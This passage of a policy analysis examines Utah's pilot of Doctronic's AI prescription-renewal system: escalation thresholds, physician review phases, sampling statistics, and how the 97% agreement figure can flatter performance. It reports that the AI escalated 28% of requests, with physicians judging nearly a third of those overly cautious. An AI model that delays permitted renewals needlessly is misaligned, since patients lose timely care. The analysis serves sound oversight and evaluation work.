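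It is safer to write fixed rules for known dangers and missing information, and to let the model's uncertainty add escalations but never cancel one. The model could then refer a patient who sleeps in a chair to a physician even if no rule required it, but it couldn't cancel the escalation of a patient on apixaban who reports bleeding. The agreement doesn't settle whether the model may override a fixed warning.

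### How likely an error has to be

No system can escalate every case that carries some risk, because every case does. A simple calculation shows where the line should fall. It uses four quantities:

- p is the chance that the renewal is wrong
- H is the harm if a wrong renewal goes ahead
- s is the chance that the clinician catches the error
- C is the cost of the review, including the clinician's time and the delay to the patient

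If the system renews without review, the expected harm is p × H. If it escalates, the clinician misses the error with probability 1 − s, so the expected harm falls to p × (1 − s) × H, but everyone also bears the cost C. Escalation is better when

p × H > p × (1 − s) × H + C

which simplifies to

p × s × H > C, or p > C ÷ (s × H).

If H = 1,000, s = 0.7 and C = 5, the threshold is 5 ÷ 700, or about 0.7%, so the system should escalate whenever the chance of an error exceeds roughly 1 in 140. These values are illustrative, and the units of H and C are arbitrary because only their ratio matters. Here, the harm from a wrong renewal is 200 times the cost of a review.

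Even with these fairly moderate numbers, a system that estimates a 99% chance that a renewal is right should send it to a clinician. Its confidence scores therefore have to be precise enough to separate 99% from 99.9%, a much finer distinction than the models in Omar and colleagues' study could make.

The threshold moves a long way from one medicine to another. The values in this table are also illustrative.

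| Case | H | s | C | Escalate above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 1,000 | 0.7 | 5 | 0.7% (1 in 140) |
| Anticoagulant, with a prompt review | 5,000 | 0.7 | 5 | 0.14% (1 in 700) |
| Anticoagulant, patient runs out while waiting | 5,000 | 0.7 | 50 | 1.4% (1 in 70) |
| Antihistamine for hay fever | 20 | 0.7 | 5 | 36% (about 1 in 3) |

A wrong antihistamine renewal might leave someone drowsy or still sneezing, so it makes sense to ask a physician to review the case only if something is probably wrong. A wrong renewal of an anticoagulant, a drug that reduces clotting, can cause a major bleed, so even a very small chance of error justifies a review. A single threshold for all 190 medicines would send physicians far too many antihistamine renewals or far too few anticoagulant renewals. Doctronic has not disclosed whether its thresholds vary by drug.

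The two anticoagulant rows differ only in the harm from waiting, yet that difference moves the threshold tenfold. A gap in apixaban can lead to a clot, so a slow review can itself do serious harm. It is better to have a physician respond the same day, or to provide a short supply to cover the wait, than to let the system renew more anticoagulants without review. Utah's emergency supply rule could also help if the pharmacist is willing to use it.

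The value of s also depends on what the clinician can see. If the clinician has no blood results either, s might be 0.2 instead of 0.7, and the threshold in the starting example rises from 0.7% to 2.5%. Under the formula, fewer cases would then go to the clinician, because the review achieves less. The arithmetic is correct, but sending fewer cases is a poor policy when someone could order the blood test.

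The hardest number to obtain is p. The model's stated confidence is a weak guide, so a better estimate would come from physicians' findings in similar cases, grouped by medicine and by what the patient reported. Early in the pilot, these groups will be tiny for all but the most common drugs. Until there is enough data, using a fixed rule for a dangerous combination amounts to assuming that p is above the threshold, which is usually a safe assumption for an anticoagulant.

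### Too few escalations and too many

The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, pointed out in a letter to the chair of Utah's medical licensing board that wrongly continuing a treatment and wrongly interrupting it can both cause serious harm. A system that escalates too few cases mostly causes harm by continuing treatments that should have stopped, but escalating too many can also cause harm by interrupting treatments that should have continued.

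So far, the reported errors have tended to be overcautious. According to TechTarget, the system escalated 28% of cases in the first five months. Physicians judged 69% of those escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious, so nearly 9 of every 100 requests were escalated unnecessarily. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides for the medical licensing board described the overcaution as "good", and the state's AI office has said it isn't rushing to reduce it.

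The state is right not to rush. With a threshold near 0.7%, most escalated renewals should turn out to be fine, so an overcaution rate of 31% looks modest. The comparison is loose, though, because the physicians judged whether it was reasonable to escalate, not whether the renewal would have been wrong. A request for a new kidney test can be appropriate even if the result is normal.

Unnecessary escalations still take up physicians' time. At the pilot's rate, 1,000 requests would produce 280 escalations. If each took a physician ten minutes, which is a guess, they would require about 47 hours of work, including more than 14 hours on escalations that the physicians considered unnecessary. A small team could handle this at first. If demand grew faster than the team, patients would wait longer and physicians would have less time for each case, so C would rise and s would fall in the formula.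 If the chance of catching an error dropped from 0.7 to 0.35, each review would prevent half as much harm.

Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that Doctronic can "tune the system" to approve more medications in response to the overly cautious decisions. Out of 1,000 requests, about 87 were unnecessary escalations. Under the same illustrative values, reviewing them was a burden of 87 × 5 = 435 units, while reviewing a wrong renewal prevents an average of 700 units of harm (0.7 × 1,000). Tuning that eliminated all 87 would therefore do more harm than good, on average, if it also let through just one wrong renewal that would otherwise have gone to a physician.

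Adjusting the threshold for one medicine at a time would be much safer than making the whole system less cautious. Doctronic could start with antihistamines, where the threshold is already high, and leave the threshold for anticoagulants unchanged. It is unclear whether the company would need permission for either change. The agreement requires the state's written approval for amendments to the proposal, but the thresholds aren't in the proposal, so changing one may not count as an amendment. The state could close this gap by using its power to require further safeguards, or at least by asking for every threshold change to be listed in the monthly reports.

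The feedback is also biased, because unnecessary escalations are easier to notice than missed ones. When the system escalates a case unnecessarily, a physician reads it and says so, and the patient may complain about the wait. A missed escalation looks like an ordinary renewal and leaves the patient satisfied. While physicians check every decision, they can report both kinds of error. Later, when they check only a fraction of the renewals, complaints about overcaution will keep arriving while most missed escalations go unnoticed. The agreement calls for a quarterly analysis of escalated cases in the third phase, but this analysis can't find missed escalations because they aren't among the cases it examines.

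### Patients who learn which answers work

Everything so far depends on patients answering honestly and accurately. Many will try to, but a patient with two tablets left may decide that her dizziness isn't worth mentioning, because she has a strong reason to avoid delay and may also believe that seeing a doctor will cost her $39.

Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* raised the concern that people with substance use disorders could manipulate the system to obtain medicines. The system does not renew controlled substances, which removes much of that danger. A more likely problem is someone who wants to keep taking an ordinary medicine and has worked out how to get it quickly.

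Patients can learn fairly easily which answers trigger an escalation. A patient who receives 30 days' supply at a time repeats the interview every month. If she mentions bruising in March and has to wait for a physician, she knows to leave it out in April. She could even try again the same afternoon. Doctronic verifies her identity at each request, which helps stop her from using several accounts, but the agreement doesn't specify what happens when someone starts over after an escalation and changes her answers.

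A simple fix would be to send every request for a medicine to a physician after the patient reports a warning sign, until a clinician has resolved the case. The system already logs every decision point, so it could also compare a new interview with the earlier one. An answer that changes from "yes" to "no" within a day fits the agreement's trigger for conflicting information, if Doctronic counts the change as a conflict.

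Other misreports are honest mistakes. Many people don't think of ibuprofen as a medicine, or don't know that Aleve is naproxen. The dispensing record won't reveal these mistakes, because it generally doesn't include painkillers bought without a prescription. Questions that name the common brands would catch more of these cases than a general question about other medications. It would also help to tell patients at the start that a "yes" leads to a conversation with a doctor and perhaps a short supply, not a refusal.

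Patients lie to doctors too, and hurried clinic staff may not ask about painkillers. Oskowitz has argued, according to Medical Economics, that the AI makes checks that doctors skip. It could well ask questions that they don't, but a physician on a video call can also ask to see the patient's arms, and a pharmacist may notice that the patient looks unwell.

The risk of manipulation is a weak reason to keep symptom-based triggers secret, since patients see the questions and quickly discover the effects of their answers. It is a somewhat stronger reason to keep numerical thresholds secret, but the state could show those to the medical board or an independent evaluator without putting them on a website.

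### A patient on apixaban with new bruises

Suppose a 74-year-old woman who takes apixaban for atrial fibrillation has four days of tablets left and asks Doctronic for another 90 days. During the interview she mentions bruises on her forearms that she can't explain. She has also started taking something for a sore knee.

Her identity matches the label, and Surescripts shows the same dose and no newer prescription. The painkiller isn't in the records because she bought it at a supermarket. If she had said nothing, her request would have looked like a routine renewal.

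The system must next find out what the painkiller is. If it is acetaminophen, the bruising still needs attention, but the painkiller is a less likely cause. Naproxen would be more dangerous. It makes platelets less able to form a clot and can irritate the stomach lining, so taking it with apixaban raises the risk of serious bleeding. It can also impair the kidneys, which clear part of the apixaban. She checks the box and finds it is naproxen. If she had been unable to say, the system should have assumed the more dangerous possibility.

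Several triggers now apply. The interaction check should flag the two drugs, and the bruising suggests a complication of the medicine. Under the screening rule that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed in May, either answer alone would send her to a physician. That rule is better than the agreement's general language because it doesn't depend on the model's assessment of severity. Bruising is common on apixaban, so a model could reasonably classify it as minor and approve the renewal.

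The threshold calculation gives the same result by a wide margin. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a plain 90-day renewal would be wrong, and keep the illustrative anticoagulant values of H = 5,000 and s = 0.7. A review would prevent 0.10 × 0.7 × 5,000 = 350 units of expected harm. Its downside would be 5 units if it is prompt, or 50 if she runs out of tablets while she waits. Even with a 2% chance of error, the benefit would be 70 units, so the system can get this case right without a precise estimate.

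The system does need to know how urgent the case is, so before placing her in any queue it should ask about black stools, blood in her urine, coughing up blood, a severe new headache, confusion, weakness on one side, and any recent blow to the head. If she answers yes to any of these, she needs emergency care, and telling her that a physician will be in touch would be dangerous. The state's proposed screening covers most of these signs but escalates them all to a physician. The agreement promises immediate attention for urgent cases but doesn't define which cases are urgent.

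She answers no to all of them, so the case goes to a Doctronic physician the same day. The physician shouldn't simply refuse, because the patient would run out of apixaban in four days and her risk of a stroke would rise, but shouldn't just approve the 90 days either. A reasonable plan would be to have her stop the naproxen, suggest acetaminophen for the knee if it is safe for her, look at the bruises on video, and order blood tests of her hemoglobin, platelets and kidney function. If nothing points to serious bleeding, a short supply of apixaban would keep her protected until the results arrive.

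The kidney test could also affect her dose. For atrial fibrillation, doctors usually halve the dose of apixaban when a patient meets two of three conditions: age 80 or over, body weight of 60 kilograms or less, or creatinine of at least 1.5 milligrams per deciliter. At 74 she doesn't meet the age condition, but if she weighs 57 kilograms, a creatinine result of 1.5 or higher would qualify her for the lower dose. The agreement doesn't allow the AI system to make that change, and without her weight and a creatinine result, the system couldn't determine that she needed it.

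The case could still go wrong after the system correctly escalates it. The eight topics in the agreed interview don't include how many tablets the patient has left, so the physician might not realize that she has only four days' supply. If nobody calls her, she might start a new request and answer no to the questions about bruising and painkillers. The system should send that request to the physician too, along with her earlier answers.

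## How many decisions clinicians check and what that can reveal

Escalation protects the patient with the bruises only if the system classes the bruises as serious. If it had classed them as minor and approved 90 more days of apixaban, the interview record would contain evidence of the mistake, but a clinician would find it only by checking the approved renewal. The number of approved renewals that clinicians check depends on the phase of the pilot.

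### The three phases

The agreement that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signed with Doctronic has three phases of review.

| Phase | Whom it covers | What clinicians check | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| One: pre-issuance review | The first 250 patients | Every decision | Before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two: retrospective review | The next 1,000 patients | Every decision | After it has gone |
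| Three: sampled review | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals | Monthly |

In phases one and two, physicians assess whether each decision was clinically appropriate, whether the system took an accurate medication history and screened effectively for drug interactions, and how well it judged symptoms. Phase three adds a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and an annual review of performance and outcomes.

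Clinicians who review a renewal before it is issued can stop a false approval from reaching the pharmacy, but those who review it afterward must do so quickly to prevent harm. The agreement sets no deadline for these later reviews, though the Utah Division of Professional Licensing told the medical board in April that clinicians would have to review each case "soon after" the prescription goes out.

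A short delay in review often matters less for a renewal than for a new medicine, because the patient is already taking the drug. If her potassium has been rising on sacubitril-valsartan, a review two days into a 90-day supply can still spare her the remaining 88 days of it, but a review a month into a 30-day supply comes too late to spare her any. Some errors are dangerous from the first dose, such as restarting lisinopril in a patient who has since switched to sacubitril-valsartan, and even a two-day delay may be too long to catch them safely.

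In phase three, clinicians read at most 10% of the renewals. Because the sample is monthly, even a patient whose case is included could wait weeks for a review. The sample is mainly useful for estimating how often the system is wrong.

### 250 patients, or 250 for each kind of medicine?

Published accounts differ on what the 250 counts. The signed text refers to the first 250 patients "processed through the system", with no mention of drug classes, and the commentary *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* reads it that way. But Medical Economics reported in January that Doctronic requires physicians to review the first 250 decisions in each drug class. The law firm Dinsmore gives the same rule in its summary, *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. The physician Saag also gives it in *AI Prescribing Has Entered the Chat* and describes it as a state requirement. In November, Nonalgorithmic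 applied both the 250 and the 1,000 to each group of medicines.

The state's documents indicate that the binding rule is the less demanding version, 250 patients in total. Officials described all three phases to the medical board in April without mentioning classes. Utah has a similar agreement with Legion, a company whose AI system renews psychiatric medicines. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes reviews of the first 250 requests in that pilot and then the next 1,000, also without dividing them by medicine. The Office's director can amend Doctronic's plan in writing, so the rule could have changed since the signing, but neither the April letter nor the May memorandum mentions a change.

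The stricter version may be Doctronic's own policy, which would fit the wording in Medical Economics. The agreement allows the company to review more than the minimum, but it could drop a voluntary policy without asking anyone.

The two versions differ enormously in practice. The signed formulary sorts its 192 entries into nine classes, so a count for each class would mean 2,250 cases before the system could issue any class of medicine without prior approval, and another 9,000 with retrospective review. It could also take years. According to data published by the Utah radio station KUER and summarized by Nonalgorithmic, Doctronic received 2,317 requests from January through September. The class of drugs that reduce clotting has five entries. If requests were spread evenly over the formulary, about 60 would have been for those five, and it would take more than three years to reach 250. The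 contract can last two at most. (Apixaban is a common drug, so the real share may be higher.)

Doctronic had probably passed 250 patients by September, but that alone wasn't enough to begin phase two, because officials had said that the company must also show consistent safety first.

Even the signed version is unclear about returning patients. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many people come back almost immediately to renew a second or third medicine. If the first 250 patients average two renewals each, physicians will check 500 decisions in phase one. It is also unclear whether a phase-one patient who returns after that phase ends still gets pre-issuance review. Legion's pilot avoids both problems by counting requests rather than patients.

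Accounts of phase two also conflict. Fierce Healthcare reported that the company will sample 10% of cases in that phase, and HLTH (2026), a health industry events company, described the same sequence. But the agreement requires review of every decision for all 1,000 patients. With 10% sampling, physicians would read the cases of about 100 of those patients, far fewer than in phase one, just as the system began issuing prescriptions on its own.

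### What a clean record proves

Suppose physicians check 250 approvals and find no errors. The true error rate could still be well above zero, because a system that averages one error per 200 cases will often make none in 250.

If each renewal has a chance p of being wrong, the chance of finding no errors in n renewals is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the error rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

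(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 250 reviews find no errors, the limit on p is 1.2%, and for 1,000 such reviews, it is 0.3%.

At 10,000 renewals a month, an error rate of 1.2% would mean 120 wrong renewals a month, and 0.3% would mean 30. These are upper limits, and the true numbers could be much lower, but a clean record of that length can't rule them out.

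Three things make the real limits weaker:

- **Escalated cases.** Only an approval can be a false approval. At the 28% escalation rate that TechTarget reported, 250 patients with one request each would produce 180 approvals and a limit of 1.7%. For 1,000 patients, the limit would be about 0.4%.
- **Missed errors.** If reviewers catch only 60% of the errors they see, the limit is 3 ÷ (0.6 × n). That is 2% for 250 approvals and 0.5% for 1,000.
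- **Changes to the system.** The calculation assumes that the system stays the same. The agreement provides for regular updates and for training that uses clinical outcomes, so the 1,000th review may concern noticeably different software from the first.

Whether a given limit on the error rate is low enough depends on the medicine. Showing that the rate is below the illustrative escalation threshold would take about 7 reviews with no errors for an antihistamine (threshold 36%), 420 for the starting example (0.7%) and 2,100 for an anticoagulant such as apixaban with a prompt review (0.14%). A sample of 250 patients is therefore much larger than necessary for the antihistamine and much too small for the anticoagulant.

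Nonalgorithmic reports that 13 of the pilot's reviewed renewals raised safety concerns on which both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI, and that the AI completed fewer than 600 requests. If those requests are the renewals that physicians reviewed, the rate of such concerns is at least 2%. A safety concern isn't necessarily a harmful error, and review before issuance should have stopped these renewals from reaching a pharmacy. The rule of three doesn't apply here because reviewers found problems. For 13 in 600, the 95% confidence interval is about 1.2% to 3.7%.

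### How a total count hides a dangerous medicine

Counting all medicines together would matter little if the system were about equally reliable on each. Utah doesn't assume that it is, since in May its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed extra safeguards for only a few drugs.

Suppose that 2% of renewals are for apixaban and that the system gets 5% of those wrong, perhaps because it has no kidney results. It gets only one in 2,000 of all other renewals wrong. The overall error rate is then about 0.15%, or one in 670, which looks reassuring despite the much higher rate for apixaban.

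A review of 1,000 renewals would include only 20 for apixaban. If one apixaban patient in 20 is getting a renewal she shouldn't, the chance that all 20 reviewed renewals are correct is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so reviewers could easily find no errors. A review of 250 renewals would include only five for apixaban, and the chance of finding no errors among them rises to 77%.

If all 1,000 reviews were clean, the 0.3% limit would apply to the mix of medicines as a whole, not to each medicine in it. For apixaban alone, 20 clean reviews give a limit of 14%. Five give a limit of 45%, so they provide very little information. These two figures come from the exact formula because 3/n overstates the limit when n is this small. If the 1,250 patients in phases one and two were spread evenly over 190 medicines, there would be fewer than seven cases per medicine.

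Doctronic's classes don't group medicines by danger, which limits how much counting by class would help. The cardiovascular class has about 40 entries, and at signing it included flecainide and sacubitril-valsartan alongside statins and fish oil. The inflammation and pain class mixes long-term prednisone with antihistamines. A run of 250 cardiovascular renewals with no errors found could consist almost entirely of statins and common blood pressure tablets.

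It would be better to group medicines by what could go wrong. Drugs that can cause serious bleeding could form one group, and drugs whose safety depends on kidney function or potassium levels could form another. Each group would need its own minimum number of reviews before physicians stopped approving those renewals in advance. Antihistamines could then move ahead quickly while anticoagulants stayed in phase one, for the whole contract if necessary.

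### What a 5% or 10% sample would find

Suppose the system has reached phase three and issues 10,000 renewals a month, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a harmful error. About ten patients a month would receive a harmful renewal. The chance that a sample of n renewals contains at least one is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Sample | Renewals read | Chance that the sample contains a harmful error | Chance that reviewers find one, if they catch 60% |
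|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 39% | 26% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 63% | 45% |

With a 5% sample, reviewers would find no errors in roughly three months out of four. On average, they would take almost four months to find the first error, and by then nearly 40 patients would have received a harmful renewal. With a 10% sample, they would take a little over two months, and about 22 patients would have received one.

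A month with no errors found is therefore weak evidence of safety. Over a year, though, a 5% sample would include 6,000 renewals, enough to estimate the overall error rate reasonably well if the system didn't change much during that time.

The pilot is far smaller than this example. If the AI completed fewer than 600 requests in nine months, it averaged at most about 67 a month, so a 5–10% sample would be three to seven cases a month. After a year, reviewers would have read between 40 and 80 cases. Even if they found no errors, the true error rate could be as high as 7% with 40 cases or 4% with 80. Sampling a percentage reveals very little about a small program, so Utah should also set a minimum number of cases to review. A rule that clinicians read every renewal until the volume passes, say, 500 a month would be simple to enforce.

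The agreement also doesn't say who chooses the sample. It calls for a "structured sampling approach", and officials later told the medical board that the sampling would be random. The state should decide who chooses before phase three begins. If Doctronic's staff could pick which cases to review, the error rate in the sample might be very different from the rate in the unreviewed cases, even if the staff had good intentions.

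### Reading more of the risky cases

Simple random sampling gives each renewal the same chance of review, so reviewers spend most of their time on common, safe medicines. Risk-weighted sampling makes dangerous cases more likely to be reviewed.

Suppose that 500 of the same 10,000 monthly renewals are for high-risk medicines and account for five of the ten harmful errors. Reviewers have time to read 500 cases a month.

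| | High-risk medicines | Other medicines |
|---|---|---|
| Renewals in the month | 500 | 9,500 |
| Harmful errors expected | 5 | 5 |
| Cases read, simple random sample | 25 | 475 |
| Cases read, risk-weighted sample | 250 | 250 |

The risk-weighted sample raises the chance that reviewers see at least one harmful error from 39% to 93%, while the number of cases they read stays the same. If they catch 60% of the errors they see, the chance that they catch at least one rises from 26% to 79%.

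The raw results would now exaggerate the overall error rate, because half of the sample comes from the riskiest 5% of renewals. Suppose for simplicity that reviewers catch every error they see and find three in one month, all among the high-risk medicines. Three errors in a sample of 500 is 0.6%, six times the true rate of 0.1%.

The correction counts each error as the number of renewals it represents. Reviewers read one in two of the high-risk renewals and one in 38 of the others, so an error counts as two in the first group and 38 in the second. The three errors become 3 × 2 = 6 in 10,000, or 0.06%.

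This method is unbiased, meaning that its estimates are right on average over many months. The average number of observed errors is 2.5 in the high-risk group and 5/38 in the other group. Each of these averages counts as five errors in the estimate, which gives the true total of ten.

A single month's estimate can still be misleading. If reviewers had also found one error among the other medicines, the estimate would have jumped from 6 errors to 44. Simple random sampling has a similar problem, because each error found counts as 20. In this example, the monthly estimate is typically off by about 14 errors under both methods. Risk weighting therefore lets reviewers find far more of the dangerous errors without making the overall estimate less precise.

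The correction works only if every renewal has some chance of being selected for review and the company records that chance before anyone reads the case. If reviewers never looked at antihistamine renewals, no correction could account for the errors in them. Reviewing some cases presumed safe also guards against a wrong guess about which medicines are risky.

Reviewers could weight the sample by symptoms as well as by medicine, reading more of the cases in which a patient reported a new symptom but the system approved the renewal anyway. That group would include the apixaban patient if the system had approved her renewal despite her bruises. The agreement doesn't rule out weighting, since a sample can be random within each group.

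### Physicians' time

No published document reports how long Doctronic's physicians spend on a review, so the estimates below assume five minutes to check an approval and ten to handle an escalated case. They also assume one request per patient and the 28% escalation rate from the first five months. They leave out second opinions, which physicians give when the first reviewer disagrees with the system.

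| Work | Approvals checked | Hours on approvals | Hours on escalations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase one, 250 patients | 180 | 15 | 12 |
| Phase two, 1,000 patients | 720 | 60 | 47 |
| Phase three, 10,000 renewals a month, 5% sample | 500 | 42 | 648 |
| The same month, 10% sample | 1,000 | 83 | 648 |
| The same month, every renewal | 10,000 | 833 | 648 |

At this scale, going from full review to a 5% sample would cut the work from about 1,480 hours a month to 690, a reduction equal to about five full-time physicians. Escalated cases would take up most of the remaining time. Doubling the sample to 10% would add only 42 hours, or 6% of the total, so there is little reason to choose 5%.

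The saving depends heavily on how long each check takes. Reading all 10,000 renewals would take 333 hours at two minutes each and 1,667 hours at ten. Two-minute checks would presumably catch fewer errors than ten-minute ones, which may make the fastest full review the least useful.

At the pilot's present size, workload is not a good reason for physicians to stop reading every request. Even at ten minutes each, all 2,317 requests from January through September would have taken about 386 hours, or about ten hours a week, which one part-time physician could handle. Doctronic may have other reasons to want phase two, such as faster service and the chance to show that the system can work alone.

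The state has also recruited ten volunteer clinicians, who are checking the company's reported figures, according to Nonalgorithmic. If each gave two hours a month and spent five minutes on each case, together they could read about 240 cases a month. That would be a useful independent check now, while there are few renewals, but at 10,000 renewals a month it would cover only 2.4% of them.

### How physicians audit human prescribers

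A 5–10% sample is not unusual by the standards for human clinicians. Some states require a physician to review a share of the charts of nurse practitioners or physician assistants, who can diagnose and prescribe with varying degrees of independence. Missouri has required a collaborating physician to review at least 10% of a nurse practitioner's charts every two weeks, and 20% of those in which the nurse prescribed a controlled substance, which is a basic form of risk-weighted sampling. Tennessee has required physicians to review 20% of charts every month. Other states set no percentage, and Utah lets experienced nurse practitioners work without routine chart review by a physician.

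These comparisons give some support to phase three, since nobody reads every prescription a competent nurse practitioner writes. But a chart audit is only one check on her. She can also lose her license, and her caseload limits the damage she can do before someone notices a bad habit.

An AI system can repeat the same mistake with every similar patient in the state. This makes errors easier to find in one respect, because each case that reviewers read is evidence about all the others. Reviewing 10% of a nurse's 300 monthly visits means reading 30 charts, while reviewing 10% of 10,000 AI renewals means reading 1,000, which gives a much better estimate of the error rate.

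A software update can change how the system handles all of its patients overnight, whereas a nurse who has practiced safely for five years will probably practice in much the same way next month. After a major update to Doctronic's system, earlier reviews would be weaker evidence of how it performs, and physicians should return to reading every renewal for a while, starting with the medicines that could do the most harm.

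## What agreement with physicians shows

Having physicians read more renewals helps only if their opinions are a good measure of safety. Doctronic's headline result relies on those opinions. As Nonalgorithmic notes, the company has said publicly that its AI system agrees with doctors 97% of the time and that there have been no adverse events.

### Where the 97% comes from

The 97% figure also appears in the results for the first five months, which the state published in May 2026 from reviews by Doctronic's own physicians. Fierce Healthcare reported that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the first physician to review the case agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as confirmatory lab results, and a second physician reviewed the case. The 97% is the share in which at least one of the two physicians considered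 the renewal appropriate.

A renewal that one physician questioned and another accepted therefore counts as agreement. The figure also leaves out the 28% of cases that the system escalated. Scaled to 1,000 requests, the first physicians' opinions come out like this:

| System's decision | Physician would have renewed | Physician wanted more information or agreed with escalating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
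| Approve | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| Escalate | 87 | 193 | 280 |
| Total | 742 | 258 | 1,000 |

The system and the first physician agreed on 848 requests (655 + 193), or 85%. In more than half of their disagreements, the system was unnecessarily cautious. That is the safer kind of mistake, so the 65 approvals that a physician questioned matter more.

The state's data sheet attributes the gap between 91% and 97% to normal disagreement among reviewers, and adds that the second physician usually saw no need for the extra information. That may well be right in a given case. But this way of counting can only raise the score, because the second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, not the 91% that the first had approved.

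The data for January through September, which the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and KUER published on October 22, are harder to interpret. The AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests. At its earlier approval rate of 72%, it would have approved about 1,670. Escalation can't explain the difference unless the system had begun escalating a much larger share of requests since the spring.

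The 72% may count only requests that reached a decision. Fewer than 600 approvals would then mean at most about 830 decisions, and roughly 1,480 requests would have ended earlier. Those patients may have given up, asked for a medicine that isn't on the list, failed the identity check or chosen a doctor instead. Nonalgorithmic gives no breakdown.

A patient who asked for an excluded medicine lost a few minutes, but one whose label didn't match her ID may have run out of tablets. An agreement rate wouldn't show this, because no physician reviewed her request. According to Healthesystems, Doctronic's monthly reports must list requests, acceptances, denials and the physicians' decisions, so the state should be able to account for most of the missing requests.

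The 13 renewals that both physicians questioned on safety grounds are consistent with the 97% figure. If 97% of the 600 approvals were accepted by at least one physician, both physicians rejected the other 3%, or 18 renewals. The 13 are probably most of those 18.

It is unclear how dangerous those 13 renewals were. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that Doctronic had used a published risk scale to grade its disagreements with physicians and had rated none worse than "minor-to-moderate risk". That update came too early to cover all 13. Because Doctronic graded only disagreements, a renewal that the system and the physician both wrongly approved would not receive a grade.

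### The study of 500 urgent-care visits

Before the pilot, Doctronic had tested its system on telehealth visits, a different kind of care from prescription renewal. *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025) compared the system with clinicians on 500 consecutive visits from the first week of March 2025. All eight authors worked at Doctronic, including Pavelle and Oskowitz. The study persuaded the founders that they could automate renewals, and it impressed the state, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals gets OK from Utah, stirs some debate* (2026).

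Each patient first typed answers to the AI system, which wrote a clinical note with at least four possible diagnoses and a treatment plan. A clinician then saw the patient by video and wrote a second note. The researchers had an OpenAI language model compare the two notes without revealing which came from the AI system. The top diagnosis matched in 405 cases (81%), and at least one of the four leading diagnoses matched in 477 (95.4%). The treatment plans were compatible in 496 cases (99.2%).

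The clinicians' notes were not an independent check, though. Doctronic had trained the clinicians on its system and gave them the AI's note before each visit, so some of the agreement may have arisen because the AI's plan influenced theirs.

"Compatible" was also a loose standard. The language model also scored each pair of notes for clinical similarity, and the average was only 6.1 out of 10. In one urinary tract infection case that scored 3, the AI listed a broad range of diagnoses without linking them to the key symptoms, while the clinician gave a single diagnosis and a firmer plan.

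One physician then reviewed the 97 cases in which the top diagnoses differed. (The 405 matches should leave 95, so the counts are slightly off.) The reviewer preferred the AI's note in 35 cases and the clinician's in nine. In 36 others the diagnoses were really the same, and in the last 17 the reviewer couldn't tell which was better. The paper's abstract describes all 53 of these as equivalent diagnoses. The reviewer knew which note came from the AI because its style was easy to recognize. Nobody reviewed the cases with matching diagnoses this way, so the review couldn't detect a mistake that the AI and the clinician shared.

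Doctronic's program page credits clinicians with agreeing with 99.2% of the treatment plans, but a language model made that comparison.

Even if this study had no flaws, it would show little about renewals. The most common conditions were sinusitis, influenza and bronchitis, and the median patient was 39. Such illnesses usually clear up by themselves, several treatment plans may be acceptable, and the patient can describe most of what the clinician needs to know. Whether to renew sacubitril-valsartan, by contrast, may depend on the patient's potassium level, which she can't feel. The study didn't test whether the AI would detect that a long-term medicine should be stopped, although more than half of the patients had at least two chronic conditions.

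The study offers some evidence that the system can conduct an interview and summarize it without inventing things. Hayat and colleagues found no diagnosis or treatment in the AI's notes that lacked support in the conversation, which puts the likely upper limit on the rate of such inventions at 0.7%. That ability is useful in a renewal system, but the finding doesn't show whether the system makes good decisions about renewals. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in The Philadelphia Inquirer that the state should have demanded data on refills before the launch.

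### What a program that approves everything would score

Suppose 3% of renewal requests are inappropriate, and physicians would deny those and approve the rest. A program that approves every request would agree with the physicians 97% of the time but stop none of the inappropriate renewals.

A more useful system could easily score lower on agreement with physicians. In this illustrative table, the system escalates 60 of 1,000 requests, and the physicians' judgments are assumed to be correct.

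| System's decision | Renewal appropriate | Renewal inappropriate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 930 | 10 | 940 |
| Escalate | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Total | 970 | 30 | 1,000 |

This system agrees with the physicians on 950 requests, or 95%. That is two percentage points lower than the program that approves everything, but this system stops 20 bad renewals.

Sensitivity captures that difference. It is the share of inappropriate renewals that the system catches:

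sensitivity = 20 ÷ 30 = 67%

The program that approves everything has a sensitivity of zero. Because a system that escalated everything would reach 100%, a report of sensitivity should also give the share of good renewals that the system delays. In this example, that share is 40 ÷ 970, or about 4%.

Another remedy is to subtract the agreement that would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa does this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

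To find chance agreement, imagine that the system still approves 94% of requests and the physicians 97%, but that the system picks its cases at random. Both would approve 0.94 × 0.97 = 91.18% of requests, and both would hold back 0.06 × 0.03 = 0.18%. Chance agreement is therefore 91.36%, and

kappa = (0.95 − 0.9136) ÷ (1 − 0.9136) = 0.42

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. For the program that approves everything, chance agreement is 97%, the same as its observed agreement, so its kappa is 0.

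Kappa ranks the two systems correctly, but it weights a delayed antihistamine and a missed bleed equally. Sensitivity is a better measure of safety, particularly when reported separately for the most dangerous medicines, but it is hard to estimate because the sample must contain enough inappropriate renewals.

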